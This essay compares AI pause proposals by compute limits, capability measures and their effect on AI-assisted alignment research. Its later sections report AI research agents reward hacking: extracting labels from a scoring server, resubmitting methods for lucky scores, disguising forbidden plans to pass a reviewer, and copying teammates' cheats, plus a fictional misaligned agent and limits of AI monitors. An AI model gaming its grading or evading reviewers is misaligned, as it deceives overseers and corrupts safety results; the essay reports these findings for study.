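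Tegmark also replied that a law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could require companies to show that a powerful system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. Similarly, drug makers have to provide evidence about a new drug's side effects, even though regulators don't list every possible birth defect in advance. Tegmark expected most AI products to pass easily and superintelligence to fail, because nobody could yet make a convincing case that it was safe.

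Ball observed that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. The difference matters because Tegmark at one point proposed a safety case before *launch*, which would let a company build a superintelligence privately. Aguirre's 2026 proposal would close this gap by requiring a license before development.

But they would also face another of Ball's objections, that researchers must build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. A ban would then need to exempt an approved group, which would gain a dangerous monopoly. Tegmark compared safety testing to trying a drug on a few patients before giving it to everyone. That comparison doesn't fit well with his view that with superintelligence, as with the hydrogen bomb, one mistake is too many.

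The two men also disagree about how great the danger is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence without regulation above 90 percent. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 percent, though he later said that he had made the number up on the spot. Even a clumsy ban could be worth having if the odds are close to Tegmark's, but if they are close to Ball's, the decision depends on the drawbacks of regulation.

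### When the ban could end

The first exit condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be done safely, so knowing of a safe method that the builders might ignore would not be enough. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* weakens this to "can be done". It also asks for a ban "until" the conditions are met, while the 2025 wording, "not lifted before", would let governments keep the ban afterwards.

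Neither text specifies which scientists must agree, how many, or who would decide that a consensus exists. The statement leaves open whether research done by AI systems could support such a consensus. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low risk instead. One of his readers doubted that any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions.

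"Strong public buy-in" is just as open to interpretation, but the institute released a poll that gives some idea of public opinion at the time. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The pollsters first described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and told them that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

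The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of respondents said either that developers should first prove superhuman AI safe and controllable or that they should never build it. Thirty percent chose "never", which leaves about 34 percent who wanted proof first. Unless some of the 30 percent changed their minds, even perfect proof could not raise support for building it above 70 percent.

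Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible", which the institute treats as support for the status quo. Tegmark claimed on this basis that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because the 95 percent includes people who were undecided and roughly 11 percent who favored development through normal business processes, which many people would also consider the status quo.

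The poll supports the broad reading more than the narrow one. In it, 57 percent of respondents also opposed developing "expert-level AI" under current conditions, and the pollsters described such AI as able to carry out original research without human guidance. The narrow reading would leave these systems legal.

Some answers were inconsistent, however. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

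*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports the institute's February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, who chose between pairs of opposing statements. This time 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Because the institute changed both the question format and the population, the higher figure doesn't establish that opposition had grown.

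## Comparing the limits by computation and by capability

The Statement on Superintelligence gives no number, the 2023 letter uses an existing model as its limit, and MIRI's limit is a number of operations. Ranking the five proposals from strict to lenient therefore requires a common scale, and the ranking depends on which scale is chosen. MIRI sets the lowest limit in computation, but it would now permit some new models that PauseAI would ban. Because MIRI published last, its halt would also have left stronger existing models in use than the earlier proposals would have.

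### The limits in computation

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, based on the chips used and the length of the run. It rates this estimate "low-precision". MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is the strictest, at about 5% of GPT-4's computation. PauseAI's limit of 10^25 is about half of GPT-4's computation, and the open letter sets its limit at GPT-4 itself. *AI 2027* sets no limit in computation, and in late 2025 its fictional company is already building data centers for runs of 10^28 FLOP. The Statement on Superintelligence has no place on this scale because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take.

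These gaps shrink as methods improve. At the threefold yearly fall in computation needed that MIRI cites, a 21-fold gap closes in just under three years:

ln 21 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.8 years

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so by this estimate a developer with 10^24 FLOP could match it from about the end of 2025. When MIRI published its draft in November 2025, its limit was therefore at roughly the same level of capability as the open letter's, although it was 21 times lower in computation. If the computation figure for GPT-4 is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by seven or eight months.

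DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, by which time that rate would have cut the computation needed to match GPT-4 to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used about that much, and its model scored two points higher than GPT-4 on the MMLU exam. The close match is probably partly luck, since it rests on one multiple-choice exam and two approximate figures. DeepSeek-V3 may also have been better than GPT-4 at other things, in which case the fall was faster than threefold a year.

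After one more year at the threefold rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3's performance with 10^24 FLOP, which is within MIRI's limit. But the resulting model would still score above PauseAI's MMLU limit, however little computation the developer used. By this reckoning, PauseAI's proposal has been the stricter of the two since about the end of 2025, even though its limit on computation is ten times higher.

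### Why estimates of progress differ

MIRI suspected that the threefold estimate was out of date. It wrote that newer data showed a much faster trend, but gave no number.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated a slower rate of improvement. They trained small models, pairing the published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public data from each of those years. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test result by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined reduction by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. At the high end, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains.

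| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | Time to make up a factor of 21 | FLOP for GPT-4's level in December 2026 | A new model of that level under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han's small models | 4.8 years | 2 × 10^24 | Banned |
| 3-fold | Estimate cited by MIRI | 2.8 years | 3.5 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| 10-fold | Rumors mentioned by Davidson | 1.3 years | 4 × 10^21 | Free |

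A government that adopted MIRI's draft this month would forbid, license or ignore new models as good as GPT-4, depending on which rate is right. The slowest rate is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-V3, because it implies that matching GPT-4 in December 2024 should have taken about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what DeepSeek used. The tenfold rate implies 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek used far more than that, but the rate could still be right, since DeepSeek may have built a much better model than GPT-4.

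The results differ partly because researchers measure different things. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's limit, and only public methods and data. They excluded post-training. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text.

Scale also matters because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain looks like a factor of 3.3. But if the company used its new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need just 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a factor of 2.5. Davidson guesses that the rumored tenfold gains come from the first kind of calculation. Under a fixed limit nobody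 may train anything larger, so a drafter should ask for the second kind, made at the size of the limit.

Any rate can quickly go out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, its first large training run. Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

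This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster, since larger runs also lower the loss. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress would not continue at the same speed. The jump would still matter for a treaty, because within a few months of any limit adopted in 2025, OpenAI would have applied two years' worth of better methods unless the treaty had also prevented it from using them.

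### Gains that a limit on training size misses

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining.

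Models can improve even as total training computation falls. GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, because OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training. A limit at GPT-4.5's 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have allowed GPT-5.

Of the five proposals, MIRI's draft guards best against capability gains from reinforcement learning, because it counts post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP for existing models. The open letter and PauseAI's proposal don't specify whether reinforcement learning counts. PauseAI's exam test might catch a model that improved this way, but the exam measures knowledge, and reinforcement learning has helped most in other areas. Epoch AI found that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

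The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed limits based on pretraining loss instead of computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal, under which each company would promise not to push its loss below a certain level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit would account for better algorithms, but it would miss reinforcement learning completely. Anthropic has pointed out that it might even encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, which makes their loss figures hard to compare.

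Computation at inference falls outside the limits even more easily, because none of the five proposals restricts how long a model may spend on an answer. Reasoning models use extra computation on each answer, so Epoch AI won't estimate the training computation of o1 or o3 from their test results.

A ban on training would make more computation available for this. At the end of 2025, the largest data center could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). That comes to over 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, or more than 400 runs at MIRI's limit. If the owner could no longer train large models, it could use all those chips to run the models it already had.

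### What companies could train and what they could keep running

The table gives the largest model that a company may newly train under a halt and the strongest that it may still run. It lists both models, first for a halt on the day of publication and then for one in December 2026. It includes only public models, though the companies have stronger unreleased ones. The entries for MIRI assume the threefold rate.

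| Proposal | New models, if adopted when published | Strongest in use, if adopted when published | New models, if adopted in December 2026 | Strongest in use, if adopted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Up to GPT-4's level | GPT-4 | Up to GPT-4's level | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| PauseAI, February 2025 version | Up to 10^25 FLOP and 86% on MMLU | o1 | Unchanged | The same two, unless the new agency objects |
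| *AI 2027* slowdown, April 2025 | Any size, as nothing had triggered a halt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Any size, even after a halt | All except a model under suspicion |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025, narrow reading | Anything short of superintelligence | GPT-5 | Unchanged | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| MIRI, November 2025 | Up to 10^24 FLOP, about GPT-4's level | Claude Opus 4.5 | Up to 10^24 FLOP, above GPT-4's level | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

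If each halt had begun on the day its proposal was published, the strength of the models still in use would depend almost entirely on that date. If all the halts began today, nearly all the differences between the proposals in that column would disappear. For a safety researcher who wants to know what AI help would remain during a pause, when governments are likely to adopt it therefore matters more than the FLOP limit.

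The letter's limit on new models stays at one level of capability. The capability that MIRI's limit allows rises as training methods improve until the halt begins, and should then rise very little, because the draft also restricts research into better training. How far new models would lag behind old ones also depends on that restriction. xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 460 times MIRI's limit, to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. If training efficiency tripled every year, developers working within the limit would need more than five and a half years to match Grok-3, and they might never do so if the research ban worked.

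### Time horizons of current models

Training computation is a poor guide to what the models in the last column can do, so a second scale, the time horizon, is useful. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is estimated. METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model, fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

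The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. GPT-5, released that August, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as MIRI's draft, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, by November 2026. METR had to add harder tasks to measure this because its older set was unreliable above 16 hours.

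Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI models can do doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. If this trend continues, each year of delay in adopting a halt will leave companies with models that can do tasks ten times as long.

A model with a time horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily replace an employee for three days, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can usually check the result, and the human times come from people new to the project. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did much worse at tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of alignment research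 more closely than fixing a program does.

Researchers who looked at real work found a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when given tasks from its own office. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a stricter success rate of 80 percent. The benchmark figures were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's models could reliably handle real research tasks of only about 12 minutes.

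METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A treaty that used time horizons as its limit would have to specify the tasks, the success rate and the human comparison group, or two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a model was legal.

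### Research multipliers inside laboratories

The *AI 2027* slowdown uses a third scale, the research multiplier, on which the fictional Safer-1 reaches 20 and Agent-4 reaches 70. A first independent measurement of real companies is now available for comparison.

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining data at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimate that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

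In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compare the result with their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario but is still far below 20. The two figures also cover slightly different things, because the scenario's multiplier includes only algorithms, while METR measured how fast the models improved overall, including through growth in computing power. A figure for algorithms alone would probably be somewhat higher than 1.7.

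METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This speedup is relative to the older model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But speeding up one task speeds up a whole company by less, since research also has to wait for experiments and chips.

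Skeptics plausibly argue that Anthropic's doubling could be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance, because coding agents were too weak at the time. If Anthropic got the same gain a year later, the multiplier may be barely above 1.

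Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, but that the unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. An inspector enforcing a limit based on research multipliers would need at least as much access as METR had, and the right to publish the findings.

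### Which limits developers have passed

Developers have passed every limit defined by a number or a named model. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP, and the smallest of those exceeded MIRI's limit tenfold. Grok-3 was the first model it found above 10^26 FLOP, and it projected about 30 at that scale by the start of 2027. PauseAI's limit of 10^12 parameters is harder to check because the leading companies rarely publish parameter counts, but a model that exceeds either of PauseAI's other limits is banned anyway.

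There is no public evidence that anyone has built a superintelligence. Current models lack the judgment of a good employee, and Lifland and colleagues do not expect even an AI that could replace a company's human researchers until 2027. On the narrow reading of the Statement on Superintelligence, developers have therefore not yet reached its limit. On the broad reading, which also covers the steps toward superintelligence, they have reached it if AI that speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.7 counts as such a step.

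The *AI 2027* slowdown begins when a company's newest model behaves suspiciously, which outsiders may not know about. The model's capability is easier for them to judge. At a multiplier of 50 or 70, progress would be far too fast for outsiders to miss, so probably no laboratory has a model like Agent-4 yet.

Even evaluators with access to a company's private data can find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability limit. Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR reviewed private data and agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could say only that it was "plausible" those models had already crossed the threshold.

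## Checking what AI-assisted alignment work each limit allows

If governments adopted any of the five halts today, companies could keep running their strongest public models, but alignment researchers would need more than that. They need models that show the problems they are studying, since they can't test a fix for deception on a model that never deceives. They also need permission and computing power to train altered copies of those models, known as variants. Finally, they need people who can check the AI systems' work, because a mistaken finding that a model is safe may do more harm than no finding.

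In one kind of experiment that requires all of these, an AI agent thinks of a way to make a model more honest, trains a variant that way, tests it, and then tries something else, repeating the process hundreds of times. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have run experiments like this, so their figures can show how each limit would affect such work.

### What AI agents have done

One experiment was about how people could train an AI system smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

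share recovered = (trained model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and recovered 0.97. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The researchers had expected some of the agents' successful approaches to fail. A method that recovered 0.93 used an interpretability technique to search the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones.

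Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran the variant-training experiment on a larger scale. They chose ten known failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and gave each to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier work, wrote a short paper describing its method, and waited for a monitor to approve the code. It then trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents were not allowed to copy behavior from a stronger model. The researchers threw out any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

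The agents produced 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in two of the sycophancy runs, full teams closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. On three failures, no human idea improved safety while preserving the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The difference in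 price is clearer, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The agents did no better when they started from a human's idea. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, assigning each agent a different broad direction helped considerably, because otherwise the agents converged on a few approaches.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a company would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been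 trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, which covered only the ten chosen failures.

Agents can also look for deliberately hidden problems. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and an agent that questions a model and then guesses its hidden behavior. How well each of the agent's tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Some tools revealed the right explanation, but the agent didn't always use them well.

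In all these experiments, people decided what to measure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing good tests. This is a problem for AI-assisted research, because METR's staff asked AI models to design tests and found none of the tests useful.

### Cheating, and results that did not transfer

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new data. One worked for both mathematics and programming, and the other only for mathematics. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set it up badly, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

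Some agents also engaged in reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the grading to get a good score. They could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so some found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained many copies from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after each fix. The researchers acknowledge that unlimited attempts made their final test more like practice material, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated.

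Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. But the 2.4 percent includes only cheating that the monitoring caught, and the reviewer that confirmed the suspicious cases was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents.

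Cheating can also spread within a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always fails. The instructions forbade working around the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record, 94 percent cheated, but when they saw only honest work, 4 percent did.

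Catching a cheat did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the rejected code still cheated. In another of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate kept cheating down to 20 percent when the record did not mark the earlier cheat as accepted, but when the record did, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning.

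This matters for the variant-training experiment because its agents share a forum and a leaderboard. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a single trial run, the sycophancy team's result fell from 23 to 17 percent. So the sharing that seems to make a team productive could also spread a cheat among its agents.

Vaid's percentages may not apply to alignment research, because the tasks were all programming problems that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also mostly stopped carrying over to a new problem when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and Chen and colleagues' agents start afresh after every attempt.

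The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### How much computation the experiment takes

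An H200 is as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so half an hour at full speed comes to:

1,800 seconds × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP

Variants of a frontier model take more, but how much more depends on the kind of training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. The leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, so suppose that one has a trillion parameters and learns from 2,400 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

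6 × 10^12 × 2.4 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

Large-scale reinforcement learning takes far more compute. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* estimates that xAI used at least 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on the reinforcement learning that turned Grok 3 into Grok 4.

| Work | FLOP | Under the FLOP limits in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| One variant of a small model | 1.8 × 10^18 | Free |
| All 1,601 variants together | 2.9 × 10^21 | Free |
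| One variant of a trillion-parameter model, 2,400 examples | 1.4 × 10^19 | Free |
| Fifty such variants together | 7 × 10^20 | Free |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Banned |

The last row matters because Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In *AI 2027*, such training makes Agent-4 misaligned. Somebody has to put a variant through this training to find out whether a real method still works afterward.

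### Working with GPT-4, or with o1

If the 2023 open letter had succeeded immediately, GPT-4 would have been the best assistant available. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy* gives it a time horizon of five minutes. Such a model can write a short function, draft test questions or grade answers. In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, respond to. But in the variant-training experiment, a person would have had to choose each method, repair the code, start the training and interpret the scores. Such research would have been legal but much slower.

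PauseAI's proposal of February 2025 would have let researchers keep using the stronger o1, but it might have caused more trouble for small experiments. The agency it proposes would have to approve training runs above a size such as one billion parameters, and all the small models that Chen and colleagues used are larger than that. If further training of an existing model counts as a new run, the agency would have had 1,601 applications. MIRI's draft would have required no applications, although its ban on new training starts at a tenth of PauseAI's computation limit. PauseAI could solve this problem with a general permit for small experiments.

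If governments adopted either proposal now, a strict reading could forbid anyone to train a variant of a frontier model such as Claude Fable 5.2, even if the training used only a few thousand examples and made the model safer. The variant would be a newly trained system more powerful than GPT-4, and it would score above 86 percent on PauseAI's exam. The Future of Life Institute can hardly have intended this, since its letter asked developers to make existing systems safer and better aligned. Drafters could avoid the problem by exempting small amounts of post-training.

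### What MIRI's draft leaves and what it puts in doubt

A halt on the day MIRI published its draft would have left researchers with GPT-5.1, which came out a few months before the model used for the agents in the first experiment. A halt today would leave models stronger than those in either experiment. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running these models, and alignment researchers could use them as research agents.

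The small-model experiment would also be legal under the draft's training limits. All 1,601 variants together use less than the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins, so the experiment would stay below the threshold even if inspectors added up the runs. The training would take 50 hours on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that may stay undeclared. Scher and colleagues suggest using slow cables between chips to prevent large-scale training, but these wouldn't hinder the experiment because each variant needs only one chip.

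Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, a post-training run needs approval and may use only techniques on the coalition's whitelist. This is a problem for research that aims to find new techniques. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly relied on established ones. For power-seeking, 95 percent of the agents' methods used preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The coalition could whitelist that without much risk, but researchers would have to validate an unfamiliar method in smaller runs first or get a special exemption.

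Post-training an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP is banned unless the coalition grants an exemption. Repeating Grok 4's reinforcement learning on an aligned variant would use about 1,500 times the limit. Researchers could run a much smaller version of the test, but they would have to guess whether the result holds at full scale. They also couldn't study failures that appear only in models stronger than the existing ones. The halt would prevent those failures, but researchers would have to prepare for them without having seen any.

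The restrictions on research could affect even tiny experiments, because they depend on what a method does, not how much computation it uses. A method for eliminating sycophancy is unlikely to count as progress toward superintelligence, but weak-to-strong training is more likely to. A method that gets excellent performance out of poor labels would help people supervise systems smarter than themselves, but it would also help a company train more capable models wherever correct answers are scarce. The draft's Research Controls division would have to decide which effect matters more, and it could have a defensible reason to ban one of the more promising areas of alignment research.

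### Automated alignment research under a ban on superintelligence

The narrow reading of the October 2025 statement allows every version of the experiment, including the reinforcement learning that MIRI would forbid. Companies could also build stronger agents to do the work, as long as those agents were not superintelligent.

On the broad reading, the experiment might count as automated AI research. Chen and colleagues' agents propose training methods, write the code and train the models, with no person involved between attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 helped to build a more capable AI system when it improved the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. If somebody replaced the safety tests with tests of programming skill, the same agents would be searching for ways to make AI more powerful.

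A rule that bans one use and permits the other would require inspectors to check what the agents are trying to score well on. Even that might not be enough, because Chen and colleagues reject methods that reduce a model's general abilities but have no rule against methods that increase them. An exemption for alignment research could add such a rule and fail any variant that became significantly more capable than the original. The same rule would help under MIRI's draft.

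### What the slowdown takes for granted

The fictional company OpenBrain runs the variant-training experiment with no limit on computation when it turns Safer-1 into Safer-2. Real agents have done something similar, but their goal was to raise test scores. A high score shows that a model behaved well during the test, but OpenBrain needs to know why.

In the scenario, people learn this by reading the models' reasoning. The records of real research agents are already so long that Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to read them in pieces. OpenBrain has hundreds of researchers, but its agents also produce far more work.

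*AI 2027* also assumes that an alignment method will keep working as models change. The evidence for this is mixed. Methods from small models worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the one that Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4 made no measurable difference. None of the experiments tested a change like the one from Safer-2 to Safer-3, where OpenBrain has to repeat its success on a model that has a different design and does not reason in readable English.

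The table shows what would happen to the variant-training experiment under each limit. The second column is for a halt that began when the proposal was published, and the other columns would apply at any time.

| Limit | Strongest AI help | Variants of a small model | Variants of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | GPT-4, for short tasks | Allowed | In doubt if the variant is more powerful than GPT-4 |
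| PauseAI | o1 | Allowed, perhaps only with approval | In doubt, unless the agency approves them |
| MIRI | GPT-5.1 | Allowed if the method doesn't raise capability much | Free below 10^22 FLOP, with approval up to 10^23, banned above that |
| Superintelligence ban, narrow reading | GPT-5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Superintelligence ban, broad reading | GPT-5 | Probably allowed | In doubt if AI agents run the research |
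| *AI 2027* slowdown | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Safer-1 in the story) | Allowed | Allowed |

### Whether AI-produced results could end a halt

Most of the exit conditions require someone to conclude that a future AI system would be safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why AI-produced research could lead people to the wrong conclusion even if no AI system was trying to deceive them.

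Their argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy ones, where they often can't. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the experiment implies about a more powerful model is fuzzy, and people are often bad at judging such conclusions. If developers use human approval to train AI systems to do research, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

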